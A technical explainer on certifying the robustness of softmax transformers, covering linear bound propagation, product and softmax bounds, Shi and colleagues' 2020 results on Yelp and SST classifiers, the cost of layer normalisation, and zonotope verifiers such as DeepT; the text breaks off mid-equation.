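# Verifying softmax transformers in practice: tools, vision-transformer benchmarks and certified radii

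## What must be proved about a softmax transformer and where bounds become loose

A transformer is a neural network that takes a sequence of vectors, one for each word of a sentence or each patch of an image, and mixes information between them using an operation called attention. Language models and many image classifiers are transformers. Like other neural networks, they sometimes change their answer when the input changes very slightly, such as when a word is swapped for a synonym or pixel values shift imperceptibly. Researchers can search for such inputs, called adversarial examples, but a search tries only some of the possible changes. A neural-network verifier takes a network, one input and a limit on how far that input may move, and tries to prove that the answer stays the same for every change within the limit.

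Verification is fairly mature for networks whose only nonlinear part is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Attention adds operations that most older tools could not handle. It multiplies pairs of uncertain quantities and passes the results through softmax, which turns a row of numbers into positive weights that sum to one. One option is to replace softmax with an easier function. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) mentions sparsemax, for which mixed-integer programming finds the exact worst case. Verifying a transformer that keeps its softmax requires bounds on the softmax.

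### The robustness property

Let $f$ be a classifier with one output per class, $x_0$ an input that it classifies correctly, and $c$ the class of $x_0$. The margin at an input $x$ is the lead of class $c$ over its closest rival:

$$h(x)=\min_{i\neq c}\,\bigl(f_c(x)-f_i(x)\bigr).$$

The robustness property is that $h(x)>0$ for every $x$ in a set of allowed inputs around $x_0$. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) uses this form for images, and the work on text uses the same inequality with a different set of allowed inputs. There is one difference to check for a two-class sentiment classifier and nine for a ten-class image classifier.

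Computing the smallest margin exactly is impractical for networks of any substantial size. The problem is NP-hard even for a simple ReLU network, meaning that every known exact method can become impractically slow in the worst case. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) note this in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, which they believe is the first work on verifying transformers. A verifier therefore usually computes a lower bound on the smallest margin. If the bound is positive, the property holds. If it is negative, the true margin might still be positive, so the verifier has not determined whether the property holds. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) call this outcome a false alarm in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*.

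A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it settles every instance. An instance is one network with one property and one time limit. Soundness is essential because an unsound proof is worthless. Most transformer verifiers are sound but incomplete. However, a soundness guarantee may not account for rounding in the software. In *Vertex-Softmax*, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026) note that their theorems hold in real arithmetic, while most of their reported runs use standard floating-point software, which rounds.

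A PGD attack tries to disprove a property by following the network's gradient in search of an allowed input with a negative margin. If it finds one, the property is false and no sound verifier can prove it. Failing to find one doesn't prove the property, because a better attack might succeed. A sound verifier can therefore prove at most as many instances as survive the attack, and a higher count shows that a verifier is unsound. In their 2024 paper, Shi and colleagues compared several tools on 100 handwritten digits and a small sigmoid network. The attack broke 8 of the 100 instances, leaving at most 92 to prove, but an earlier tool had reported 96 as proved, so at least four of those proofs must be wrong.

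Researchers often look for the certified radius, the largest radius at which a verifier can prove the network robust, by repeating the proof at larger and smaller radii. A small certified radius can mean either that the network is fragile or that the bound is loose. Comparing it with the distance to a successful attack helps distinguish these cases, since the true robust radius lies between the certified radius and that distance.

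### Balls around words and balls around pixels

In text, the allowed changes are made to word embeddings, the vectors that represent words at the network's first layer. In their 2020 setup, Shi and colleagues let the embedding at one or two positions in the sentence vary within distance $\epsilon$ of the original, while all other words stay fixed. They measure distance in the $\ell_1$ norm (the sum of the absolute changes), the $\ell_2$ norm (the Euclidean length) or the $\ell_\infty$ norm (the largest single change). Although almost every point in such a ball corresponds to no word, the proof covers every synonym whose embedding falls inside it, which is the use that Liu and colleagues have in mind.

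For images, the usual input set is an $\ell_\infty$ ball on pixels, in which each colour value of each pixel can change by up to $\epsilon$ independently of the others. CIFAR-10 is a collection of 32-by-32 colour photographs in ten classes, so 3,072 values can change at once in each image. A common choice for this dataset is $\epsilon=1/255$, one step on the scale of 256 brightness levels.

The radii of the two sets have no common scale. A pixel has a physical range from black to white, whereas the scale of an embedding is an arbitrary result of training. Halving every embedding and doubling it again before the next layer leaves the network's function of its words unchanged but halves every certified radius. The radius also depends heavily on the norm. For a one-layer classifier of Yelp reviews with one perturbed word, the average certified radius in the 2020 experiments was 1.809 in $\ell_1$,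 0.483 in $\ell_2$ and 0.043 in $\ell_\infty$. These numbers are for one network and one verifier, and they cannot show whether the classifier is more robust than a vision model certified at 1/255.

### One attention head

An attention head starts from a list of vectors $z_1,\dots,z_n$, the tokens. It applies three learned matrices (plus constant offsets, left out here) to each token and so produces a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. These maps are linear and cost a verifier nothing in accuracy. The attention score of position $i$ for position $j$ is then

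$$s_{ij}=\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}},$$

where $d_k$ is the length of the query and key vectors. Softmax turns each row of scores into attention weights, and the head returns the average of the values under those weights:

$$a_{ij}=\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_l e^{s_{il}}},\qquad y_i=\sum_j a_{ij}\,v_j.$$

The query and the keys determine how much weight the head gives each token, and the head uses those weights to combine the values. A final matrix maps $y_i$ back to the width of the token, and the network adds the result to the token. A small feed-forward network follows. Layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of a token's coordinates and divides by their standard deviation, comes before or after these parts, depending on the design.

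| Step | Nonlinear operations |
|---|---|
| Queries, keys, values | none |
| Attention scores | product terms, query times key |
| Softmax | exponential, then reciprocal of the sum, then a product of the two |
| Weighted sum | product terms, weight times value |
| Layer normalisation | square, square root, division |
| Feed-forward network | ReLU or a smoother activation |

Product terms are the most numerous. For a sentence of 32 words, a head with $d_k=64$ computes 1,024 scores, each a sum of 64 products, which makes 65,536 products in all. The weighted sum adds another 65,536 if the value vectors also have length 64. The same head needs only 1,024 exponentials and 32 reciprocals.

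A product is linear when one of its factors is fixed and harder to bound when both vary. If only one word of a sentence changes, nearly every attention score in the first layer has at least one fixed factor. From the second layer on, every token depends on the changed word, so both factors vary in every product. If all pixels of an image are perturbed, both factors vary from the first layer. Ataei makes this distinction precise for a single head. The exact worst case takes polynomial time to compute if the query is fixed and the tokens vary in boxes or ellipsoids, but the problem is NP-hard if the query also varies and the tokens lie in boxes, even with only two tokens.

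### What an unmodified softmax leaves open

Researchers who keep the ordinary softmax may still change other components in the table, and they often change layer normalisation. In 2020 Shi and colleagues removed the division by the standard deviation from most of the networks they tested, but kept the subtraction of the mean. They did this because the standard deviation is the root of an average of squares, and their linear lower bound on a coordinate's square is zero when the coordinate could be either positive or negative. If many coordinates could have either sign, the lower bound on the standard deviation gets close to zero, and the upper bound on the quotient becomes very large.

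For the one-layer Yelp classifier with one perturbed word in the $\ell_2$ norm, they also measured an average certified radius of 0.019 with standard normalisation and 0.483 without the division. Accuracy on clean text hardly changed (91.7% against 91.5%). The raw radii understate the difference because the two networks have embeddings of different scales. The nearest word whose substitution flips the answer was at an average distance of 15.4 in the standard network and 1.0 in the modified one. The certified radius was about 0.13% of that distance in the standard network and 48% in the modified one.

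Two networks with the same softmax, the same training data and nearly the same accuracy can differ by a factor of several hundred in how much of their robustness a verifier can prove. A result for a softmax transformer therefore means little unless the reader knows which normalisation the network uses.

### Linear bound propagation

The field's main method is linear bound propagation, best known through CROWN, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2018 for feed-forward networks. The method encloses each nonlinear operation between two linear functions and uses them, layer by layer, to bound the margin by a linear function of the input.

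Take the exponential inside softmax, and suppose the verifier already knows that a score $s$ lies in $[-1,1]$. The exponential curves upwards, so the straight line through its two endpoints lies above it and any tangent lies below it. With the tangent at zero this gives

$$1+s\;\le\;e^{s}\;\le\;1.543+1.175\,s .$$

(The lower line reaches zero at $s=-1$, which is a problem because softmax then takes a reciprocal.) The same idea works for a product of two varying quantities, with planes instead of lines.

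The propagation runs backwards from the output. Suppose the verifier has a lower bound on the margin in terms of the outputs $\hat x_i$ of layer $i$,

$$h(x)\ge A_i\hat x_i+d_i ,$$

and that it has enclosed layer $i$ between two linear functions of the layer before:

$$\underline a\,\hat x_{i-1}+\underline b\;\le\;\hat x_i\;\le\;\overline a\,\hat x_{i-1}+\overline b .$$

It then substitutes. Where an entry of $A_i$ is positive, a smaller $\hat x_i$ makes the margin smaller, so the safe choice is the lower function. Where an entry is negative, the safe choice is the upper one. Writing $A_{i,+}$ and $A_{i,-}$ for the positive and negative entries, the new coefficients and the new constant are

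$$A_{i-1}=A_{i,+}\,\underline a+A_{i,-}\,\overline a,\qquad d_{i-1}=d_i+A_{i,+}\,\underline b+A_{i,-}\,\overline b .$$

In the example, $2e^{s}$ becomes $2+2s$, and $-2e^{s}$ becomes $-3.086-2.350\,s$. This step is exact for linear layers.

At the input the verifier holds a bound $h(x)\ge A_0x+d_0$, and the minimum of a linear function over a ball has a closed form. For the $\ell_\infty$ ball on pixels it is

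$$A_0x_0+d_0-\epsilon\,\|A_0\|_1 ,$$

which is what happens when every pixel moves by the full $\epsilon$ in its most harmful direction. For word embeddings under an $\ell_p$ norm, each perturbed position subtracts $\epsilon$ times the $\ell_q$ norm of its own coefficients, with $1/p+1/q=1$. If the result is positive, the proof is complete.

The verifier gets the interval $[-1,1]$ by treating the score as an output and running the same procedure on the part of the network below it. Errors compound from layer to layer because loose bounds in an early layer give wide intervals, which force the enclosing lines further from the curve and make the next layer's intervals even wider.

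The tangent can touch the curve at any point in the interval, not just at zero, and still be a valid lower bound. The tangent closest to the curve on average may not give the best bound on the final margin. α-CROWN treats such choices as free parameters and tunes them by gradient steps on the final bound. Every allowed setting is sound, so the verifier can stop at any time and keep the best bound so far.

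### Branch-and-bound

When even the tuned bound stays negative, a verifier can divide the problem using branch-and-bound. It takes a quantity inside the network with a known interval $[l,u]$, splits the interval at a point $p$, and computes a new bound on the margin for each part. If the bound is positive, the property is proved for that part. The other parts go back into a pool for further splitting, and the whole property is proved once the pool is empty.

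Splitting helps because a curve is closer to a straight line on a shorter interval. The upper line given earlier for $e^{s}$ is up to 0.56 above the curve on $[-1,1]$. After a split at zero, the largest gap is 0.21 on $[0,1]$ and 0.08 on $[-1,0]$.

A ReLU split at zero is exactly linear on both sides, and a network has finitely many ReLUs, so the search must end. An exponential or a product of two varying quantities never becomes exactly linear, however often the verifier splits it. The gap between the function and its linear bounds therefore shrinks without vanishing, and the time limit matters more. GenBaB, a general method that Shi and colleagues introduced in 2024, can split any nonlinear operation, including at points other than zero, and has its own rules for choosing among the splits. Most of its experiments used a time limit of 300 seconds per instance.

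On selected small attention networks, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi report representative times of 0.1 to 0.2 seconds per case for CROWN, 1.5 to 3.7 seconds for α-CROWN and 268 to 395 seconds for branch-and-bound.

### Three scores between −1 and 1

A small example shows where the bounds lose accuracy. One row has three attention scores, each known to lie in $[-1,1]$, and we want to find the largest and smallest possible values of the first attention weight.

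Suppose a verifier bounds one operation at a time using plain intervals. Each exponential lies between 0.368 and 2.718, so their sum lies between 1.104 and 8.155. Dividing the smallest numerator by the largest sum, and the largest numerator by the smallest sum, puts the weight in $[0.045,\,2.463]$, even though the weight can never exceed 1. The upper bound is too high because it uses $s_1=1$ in the numerator and $s_1=-1$ in the denominator, although both are the same score.

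The exact range is easy to find here. The first weight rises with $s_1$ and falls with the other two scores, so its extremes sit at corners of the box:

$$\frac{e^{-1}}{e^{-1}+2e}\approx0.063,\qquad \frac{e}{e+2e^{-1}}\approx0.787 .$$

By symmetry, all three weights have the range $[0.063,\,0.787]$, and no tighter interval for a single weight is possible. Bounds on softmax as a whole, such as those in *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2023), are meant to avoid the kind of looseness that the step-by-step calculation produced.

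Even these perfect intervals leave out the fact that the weights always sum to exactly one. Their lower ends add up to 0.19 and their upper ends to 2.36. This loosens the bounds on the next step, the weighted sum. Suppose the three values are 10, 10 and 11. Since the weights sum to one, the output is 10 plus the third weight, so it lies between 10.063 and 10.787. A verifier that has only the three separate intervals must allow for all the weights being small together or large together, so it gets an output between about 1.96 and 24.40. That interval is 31 times as wide as the true one, and the excess grows with the size of the values, even though adding the same constant to all of them only shifts the true output by that constant.

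A verifier can repair this loss by minimising the whole weighted sum over the score box at once, but it cannot recover from the box how the scores move together. If a perturbation shifts three equal scores by the same amount, each softmax weight remains exactly one third, yet the box still allows any weight from 0.063 to 0.787. The box also omits the link between scores and values. Changing one token alters both its key and its value, and the key that draws the most attention may never occur together with the most harmful value. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi prove that no sound method can beat the exact minimum over the box unless it uses information about such dependencies. Linear bound propagation preserves some of this information because its bounds are functions of the input, but it loses part of it each time it uses intervals to choose its lines.

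Researchers differ on what makes attention hard to verify. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi blame softmax, which couples all the tokens and which earlier verifiers relax too loosely. Based on the hardness results above, Ataei argues that softmax is the tractable part and that the difficulty lies in the query-key product. These claims are compatible as far as they go, since the first concerns the slack in existing tools and the second concerns what any algorithm could achieve. But Ataei also analyzes the slack. In the second-order terms, a verifier that bounds each operation separately adds up their individual worst cases, even though no single input need attain them all. The true second-order error is the worst case for all the operations jointly. The impossible weight of 2.463 is a small example of the same mistake, involving only one exponential, one sum and one division.

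## Linear bounds for small text classifiers: Shi and colleagues, 2020

The verifier that Shi and colleagues published in 2020 extends linear bound propagation to handle attention. Earlier versions could bound a function of one variable, such as ReLU, and carry the bounds back through many layers. But they had no efficient way to bound a product of two perturbed quantities, and they became very slow on layers in which every word depends on every other word. The 2020 method addresses both problems. In 2026 Liu and colleagues still used it as their baseline and called it the state of the art.

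### Two planes around a product

Suppose the verifier already knows that $x$ lies in $[l_x,u_x]$ and $y$ in $[l_y,u_y]$. Neither $x-l_x$ nor $y-l_y$ can be negative, so their product can't be negative either:

$$(x-l_x)(y-l_y)\ge 0 .$$

Multiplying out and keeping $xy$ on the left gives a lower bound:

$$xy\;\ge\; l_y\,x+l_x\,y-l_x l_y .$$

Since $u_y-y$ is never negative, $(x-l_x)(u_y-y)\ge 0$ also holds, and this gives an upper bound:

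$$xy\;\le\; u_y\,x+l_x\,y-l_x u_y .$$

Both right-hand sides are linear in $x$ and $y$. They describe planes, one below and one above the saddle-shaped surface $xy$.

For $x$ in $[1,2]$ and $y$ in $[3,5]$, the lower plane for the product $xy$ is $3x+y-3$ and the upper plane is $5x+y-5$. At the midpoint $(1.5,\,4)$ the true product is 6, and the planes give 5.5 and 6.5. The lower plane is exact wherever $x=1$ or $y=3$. It is least accurate at the opposite corner, $(2,5)$, where it gives 8 and the true product is 10.

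The error of the lower plane is exactly $(x-l_x)(y-l_y)$, the quantity the derivation started from. Its maximum is the product of the two interval widths, so halving both intervals cuts it to a quarter, and fixing one factor removes the error.

Shi and colleagues prove that no plane that stays below $xy$ on the whole rectangle has a smaller average gap than their lower plane, and that their upper plane is optimal in the same sense. Their proof finds the constraints at the four corners and solves for the coefficients. A shorter argument for the lower plane uses the fact that the average of a linear function over a rectangle is its value at the centre, which is also the mean of its values at two opposite corners. A valid lower plane can be no higher than $l_xu_y$ at one of these corners and $u_xl_y$ at the other, so its average can be no higher than half their sum. In the example, this limit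 is $(5+6)/2=5.5$, which the plane attains.

A lower plane that is optimal on average may not be the best one for a particular proof. Starting from $(u_x-x)(u_y-y)\ge0$ gives a different lower plane with the same average gap, and any weighted mean of the two planes also has that gap. Shi and colleagues noticed the tie and took one of the two. The choice can matter a lot. If $x$ and $y$ both lie in $[-1,1]$, the plane they use is $-x-y-1$, which drops to $-3$ at $(1,1)$, although the product never goes below $-1$. The mean of the two planes is the constant $-1$, which has the same average gap and never drops below the true minimum. Later verifiers, including that of Liu and colleagues, gain accuracy by choosing or tuning the planes case by case.

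A fixed formula is faster than a search. *POPQORN* (2019), a verifier for recurrent networks, had already bounded products between planes, but it searched for the planes by gradient descent. This is slow in a transformer because attention involves so many products. With a width of 256 split evenly over four heads, as in the larger networks of the 2020 experiments, one attention layer computes about half a million products for a 32-word sentence. The closed formula needs a few arithmetic operations per product.

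### Softmax from an exponential, a reciprocal and a product

The verifier has no bound for softmax as a whole. It treats softmax as a chain of three operations and bounds each separately.

As before, the exponential of a score $s$ in $[l,u]$ lies below its chord, the straight line through the endpoints, and above any tangent. The tangent at a point $d$ gives the lower bound:

$$e^{s}\;\ge\; e^{d}\,(s-d+1).$$

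The midpoint of the interval would be the natural place for $d$, but the line has to stay above zero because of the reciprocal that follows. The tangent is lowest at $s=l$, where it is positive only if $d<l+1$. Shi and colleagues therefore set

$$d=\min\!\left(\tfrac{l+u}{2},\; l+1-0.01\right),$$

where the 0.01 is a small safety margin. Adding up the lines for all the scores in a row gives linear bounds on the denominator of softmax.

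The reciprocal $1/t$ of a positive number $t$ in $[l,u]$ also curves upwards, so the chord is again the upper bound and a tangent, this time at the midpoint $m=(l+u)/2$, is the lower one:

$$\frac{2}{m}-\frac{t}{m^{2}}\;\le\;\frac1t\;\le\;\frac1l+\frac1u-\frac{t}{l\,u}.$$

Finally, the verifier uses the two product planes to bound the attention weight, which is the exponential times the reciprocal. It bounds each product of a weight and a value in the weighted sum the same way.

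Bounding the quotient $x/y$ directly would save a step, but the corner argument fails there. For a fixed positive $x$ the quotient curves upwards in $y$, so a plane can meet it partway along an edge of the rectangle while staying below it at all four corners. (The numerical example in the 2020 appendix doesn't quite work, because the gap is smaller at a corner than at the interior point it names, but the difficulty is real.)

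The safety margin in the tangent loosens the bounds. For the earlier row of three scores, each in $[-1,1]$, the rule puts $d$ at $-0.01$, and the lower line for each exponential falls to 0.0099 at $s=-1$, where the true value is 0.368. If the verifier takes the range of the denominator from these lines, it gets $[0.030,\,8.155]$, while the true range starts at 1.104. The chord for the reciprocal then starts at a height of about 34. When all three scores are zero, the denominator is 3 and its reciprocal is 0.333, but the chord gives 21.4.

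With scores in $[-0.1,\,0.1]$, the same recipe puts the denominator between 2.7 and 3.316, and the chord gives 0.337 at the same point. So the bounds are nearly exact when the scores can move only slightly, and useless once every score in a row can move by about one unit in either direction. Errors from earlier layers widen the score intervals, which is one reason to expect looser bounds in deeper networks.

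The feed-forward parts use the standard bounds for ReLU. If the input can be negative or positive, the upper bound is the chord, and the lower bound is either zero or the input itself, whichever leaves the smaller gap.

### Backward propagation up to the attention layer, forward propagation through it

Ordinary linear bound propagation needs a separate backward pass for every intermediate quantity whose interval it uses. In a feed-forward part, these passes take little computation because the vector for one word depends only on the vector for the same word one step earlier. Once a pass goes back through an attention layer, however, each of the $n$ output positions has coefficients for all $n$ input positions. A 32-word sentence then needs 1,024 coefficient matrices instead of 32 for every pair of steps in the network. With $m$ steps, the number of matrices grows as $m^2n^2$.

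A verifier can also work forwards. It starts with the perturbed embeddings, collected in one vector $w$, and keeps a pair of linear functions of $w$ around every quantity it computes. For a query coordinate $q$ this looks like

$$\underline{\Omega}\,w+\underline{\theta}\;\le\; q\;\le\;\overline{\Omega}\,w+\overline{\theta}.$$

To bound an attention score, the verifier takes the product planes for each query–key pair, substitutes the stored functions for $q$ and $k$, and adds up the results. The sign of each coefficient again determines whether it uses the lower or the upper function. It bounds the exponential, the reciprocal and the weighted sum in the same way. Unperturbed words are constants and need no coefficients, so the verifier stores only about $mn$ matrices, which are small if only one or two words can change.

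Forward bounds are looser, however, because they can't exploit cancellation between later weights. Suppose a layer copies an uncertain quantity $h$ into two places and the next layer subtracts one copy from the other, so the result is always zero. A backward pass combines the weights first, which gives $h$ the correct coefficient of $1-1=0$. A forward pass has already replaced each copy with a lower and an upper function, so it must subtract the upper function of one from the lower function of the other. Shi and colleagues show that in a forward pass through a feed-forward network, the gap between the coefficients of the two bounding functions grows with the absolute values of the weights. The backward pass uses the signed weights, so some of them can cancel.

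The 2020 method combines forward and backward propagation. Inside each attention layer, it propagates forward from the queries, keys and values and stores the resulting functions of $w$ for the layer's outputs. To bound a quantity in a later feed-forward part, it propagates backward to the nearest attention layer below, then substitutes the stored functions to get a bound directly in terms of the input. Because the backward pass never crosses an attention layer, each position needs coefficients only for itself, which reduces the number of matrices from the order of $m^2n^2$ to the order of $m^2n$.

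To measure the saving, Shi and colleagues ran all three schemes on an NVIDIA TITAN X graphics card. Backward propagation throughout was so costly that they reduced the hidden sizes of the networks by 75% for this comparison. These are their results for one perturbed word in the $\ell_2$ norm, with average certified radii and computation times:

| Scheme | Yelp radius | Yelp time | SST radius | SST time |
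|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward throughout | 0.599 | 12.4 s | 0.366 | 12.6 s |
| Backward throughout | 0.947 | 140.4 s | 0.439 | 178.8 s |
| Combined | 0.946 | 26.0 s | 0.439 | 24.3 s |

The combined scheme certified almost as large a radius as the backward one and ran five to eight times faster across both datasets and all three norms. Purely forward propagation was about twice as fast as the combined scheme, but it lost 37% of the radius on Yelp and 17% on SST. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (2020) describes a general tool that offers backward, forward and interval propagation for arbitrary network structures. The backward bounds are also the tightest in a worked example there.

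The saving depends on only a few words being perturbed. If every position can change, as in an image with all its pixels perturbed, the vector $w$ covers the whole input and each stored matrix becomes $n$ times as wide, which removes much of the advantage. Shi and colleagues state this assumption and defend it by arguing that an imperceptible change to a text may not affect many words.

### Certified radii on Yelp and SST

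The main experiments used two collections of English text labelled positive or negative: Yelp, with 560,000 training reviews, and SST, the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, with 67,349 training sentences and fragments. Shi and colleagues trained transformers of one, two and three layers from scratch. Each had four attention heads and a hidden size of 256 in the attention layers and 512 in the feed-forward layers. Their layer normalisation did not divide by the standard deviation. Shi and colleagues left out pre-trained models such as BERT, a widely used text encoder, because they considered them too hard to verify tightly with the methods of the time. In 2026, Liu and colleagues included TinyBERT, a compressed version of BERT.

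For each network, they took 10 correctly classified test sentences of at most 32 words, perturbed each position in turn and found its certified radius. With only ten sentences, small differences between the averages mean little, but most of the differences they found are large.

The simplest method to compare with is interval bound propagation, which uses plain intervals at every step. In the other direction, the researchers needed a limit that no sound verifier could exceed. They substituted every word in the vocabulary at the perturbed position and recorded the distance to the nearest embedding that flipped the prediction. These are the averages for one perturbed word in the $\ell_2$ norm:

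| Dataset | Layers | Clean accuracy | Interval bounds | Certified radius (2020 method) | Limit from enumeration | Radius as share of limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 1 | 91.5% | 0.00031 | 0.483 | 1.005 | 48% |
| Yelp | 2 | 91.5% | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.149 | 1.103 | 14% |
| Yelp | 3 | 91.6% | 7.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.072 | 1.090 | 7% |
| SST | 1 | 83.2% | 0.00027 | 0.454 | 0.658 | 69% |
| SST | 2 | 83.5% | 3.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.315 | 0.628 | 50% |
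| SST | 3 | 83.9% | 6.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.173 | 0.590 | 29% |

Interval bounds are too loose to be useful here. In a one-layer network, they already give radii more than a thousand times smaller than linear bounds do, and each further layer shrinks the radii by a factor of 300 to 1,400. They also give the same radius in all three norms, because interval arithmetic uses only the smallest box containing the perturbation ball, and that box is the same for $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ balls of a given radius.

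Linear bounds weakened much less with depth, but the radius they certified still shrank with every layer. Between one layer and three, the average radius fell by a factor of 6.7 on Yelp and 2.6 on SST. The limit from enumeration changed little, rising by 8% on Yelp and falling by 10% on SST. The deeper networks were thus about as hard to fool by swapping a word as the shallow ones, so most of the decline probably comes from the bounds. But enumeration tests only points that correspond to words. A point between words might flip the answer at a much shorter distance, and then the true robust radius would be smaller and the verifier better than the table suggests. A gradient attack in embedding space would have helped to settle this.

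The share of the limit also fell in the other norms, from lower starting points. On Yelp, it fell from 13% to 2% in $\ell_1$ and from 27% to 3% in $\ell_\infty$. On SST, it fell from 30% to 13% in $\ell_1$ and from 32% to 13% in $\ell_\infty$.

Shi and colleagues call the remaining gap reasonable because earlier verifiers for feed-forward networks had left upper limits around ten times their certified radii. The gap for their one-layer networks is similar or smaller. But for the three-layer Yelp network, the upper limit is 15 times the certified radius in $\ell_2$, about 30 times in $\ell_\infty$ and over 50 times in $\ell_1$, and three layers is still very shallow for a transformer. Later work with zonotopes targeted deeper text encoders.

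When perturbing two words at once, Shi and colleagues used only the $\ell_2$ norm and sentences of at most 16 words. The average radius on Yelp was 0.290 for one layer, 0.078 for two and 0.035 for three. On SST it was 0.229, 0.149 and 0.083. These radii are roughly half those for one word, or slightly more. This is about what one would expect from the last step of the proof, since a second word with similar coefficients doubles the amount subtracted from the margin. They did not compute an enumeration limit for these cases because there were too many word pairs to try.

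The radii also carry some information about which words matter. A word's certified radius is small if a small change to its embedding might flip the answer. Using a one-layer network and the $\ell_2$ norm, Shi and colleagues divided each word's radius by the length of its embedding, then took the words with the smallest results in 100 SST sentences as the most important and those with the largest as the least important. SST has human sentiment labels for single words, from 0 (very negative) to 4 (very positive), so the distance from the neutral label 2 gives an independent measure of importance. The words picked as most important scored 0.57 on average, against 0.47 for words picked by gradient size and 0.45 for words picked by enumeration. The difference was far bigger for the least important words, which scored 0.01, against 0.40 for gradients and 0.24 for enumeration. Bounds that were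 loose in a haphazard way would not sort words like this. However, the test covers only one-layer networks, where the bounds are at their best.

### The division in layer normalisation

All the radii above come from networks that normalise without dividing by the standard deviation. Shi and colleagues compared these networks with standard ones on Yelp and SST, with one and two layers, and added a third variant with no normalisation. Their standard transformer normalises once after the embedding and twice in each layer, so a one-layer network normalises three times.

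For each standard normalisation, the verifier must bound a square, a square root, a reciprocal and a product, and each step adds error. The square is the most damaging step because its lower bound is zero, and the small constant under the root may be almost all that keeps the quotient finite. The first normalisation acts directly on the perturbed embedding, so the problem begins before any attention is computed.

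For one perturbed word in the $\ell_2$ norm, the average certified radii as a share of the enumeration limit were:

| Dataset and layers | Standard | No division | No normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, 1 layer | 0.13% | 48% | 49% |
| Yelp, 2 layers | 0.016% | 14% | 15% |
| SST, 1 layer | 0.082% | 69% | 71% |
| SST, 2 layers | 0.017% | 50% | 50% |

On SST, removing the division multiplied the share by over 800 in the one-layer network and by almost 3,000 in the two-layer one. Clean accuracy changed by at most one percentage point. In the two-layer networks with standard normalisation, the certified $\ell_\infty$ radius rounds to 0.000.

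The networks with no normalisation did about as well as those that kept the subtraction of the mean, which suggests that the division is what loosens the bounds. Subtracting the mean is a linear operation, so linear bounds pass through it without error. These networks were small enough to train to the same accuracy with or without normalisation, so the experiment doesn't show how much accuracy a large model would lose without the division.

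## Zonotope bounds for deeper encoders: DeepT and later tools

By the third layer, the 2020 verifier had lost most of its certified radius on Yelp. One reason is that, inside attention layers, it bounds each quantity with one linear function below and another above. These functions don't show when two quantities contain the same approximation error, so the error can't cancel later. *Fast and precise certification of transformers* (Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2021) introduced DeepT, a verifier that tracks shared errors. It encloses the possible values at each layer in a set called a zonotope and carries that set forward from the word embeddings to the output.

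### Shared noise symbols

A zonotope consists of a centre plus a weighted sum of noise symbols, which are unknown numbers between −1 and 1. Two quantities in the same zonotope might be

$$x=3+0.5\,\varepsilon_1+0.2\,\varepsilon_2,\qquad y=1+0.5\,\varepsilon_1-0.1\,\varepsilon_2 .$$

The range of each is its centre plus or minus the sum of its absolute coefficients, which gives $[2.3,\,3.7]$ for $x$ and $[0.4,\,1.6]$ for $y$. These ranges alone imply only that $x-y$ lies in $[0.7,\,3.3]$. Subtracting the expressions cancels $\varepsilon_1$ and leaves $2+0.3\,\varepsilon_2$, so the difference lies in $[1.7,\,2.3]$. A linear layer just recombines coefficients in this way and adds no error.

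Each symbol that describes the input perturbation refers to the same part of that perturbation at every layer of the network. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) defines an operation that fixes some of these symbols at chosen values, which moves their contribution into the centre and leaves a smaller zonotope.

According to the textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), Girard introduced zonotopes in 2005 for checking hybrid systems, which mix continuous motion with discrete switches, and Gehr and colleagues first applied them to neural networks in 2018. That same year, Singh, Gehr and colleagues presented DeepZ in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*. DeepZ handles ReLU, tanh and sigmoid in feed-forward, convolutional and residual networks, and its soundness guarantee covers floating-point rounding.

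To pass a zonotope through a curve, the verifier encloses the curve between two parallel lines. It keeps the line halfway between them and adds a fresh noise symbol for the remaining error. For a ReLU whose input $x$ lies in $[-1,1]$, the lines are $0.5x$ and $0.5x+0.5$, which gives

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x)=0.5\,x+0.25+0.25\,\eta,\qquad \eta\in[-1,1].$$

A zonotope has to bound a curve with parallel lines, while linear bound propagation can give its upper and lower lines different slopes, which often fits a given curve better. In exchange, the zonotope represents the error with its own symbol, $\eta$, which can cancel in later layers.

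The network in the earlier example copies a quantity and then subtracts one copy from the other. If the quantity is $e^s$ with $s$ in $[-1,1]$, a forward pass using the two separate lines given earlier for the exponential can only place the difference between about −0.72 and 0.72. In a zonotope, both copies have the same coefficients and error symbol, so the difference is exactly zero. A forward pass with zonotopes therefore avoids at least one cause of the looseness that Shi and colleagues found in forward propagation.

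### Symbols bounded together

An ordinary zonotope suits an $\ell_\infty$ perturbation because its symbols, like the coordinates of an $\ell_\infty$ ball, vary independently. It fits the other norms poorly. For example, the corners of the smallest box around an $\ell_2$ ball in 256 dimensions are 16 times as far from the centre as the ball's surface is.

DeepT's multi-norm zonotope has a second group of symbols, $\varphi$, with a limit on the length of the whole group:

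$$x=c+A\varphi+B\varepsilon,\qquad \|\varphi\|_p\le 1,\quad |\varepsilon_j|\le 1\ \text{for every } j .$$

For an $\ell_2$ ball of radius $r$ around one word's embedding, $c$ is the original embedding, $A$ is $r$ times the identity on that word's coordinates, and $B$ is zero. The errors that enter later get ordinary symbols and go into $B$. The range of coordinate $k$ is then

$$c_k\pm\bigl(\|A_k\|_q+\|B_k\|_1\bigr),\qquad \tfrac1p+\tfrac1q=1,$$

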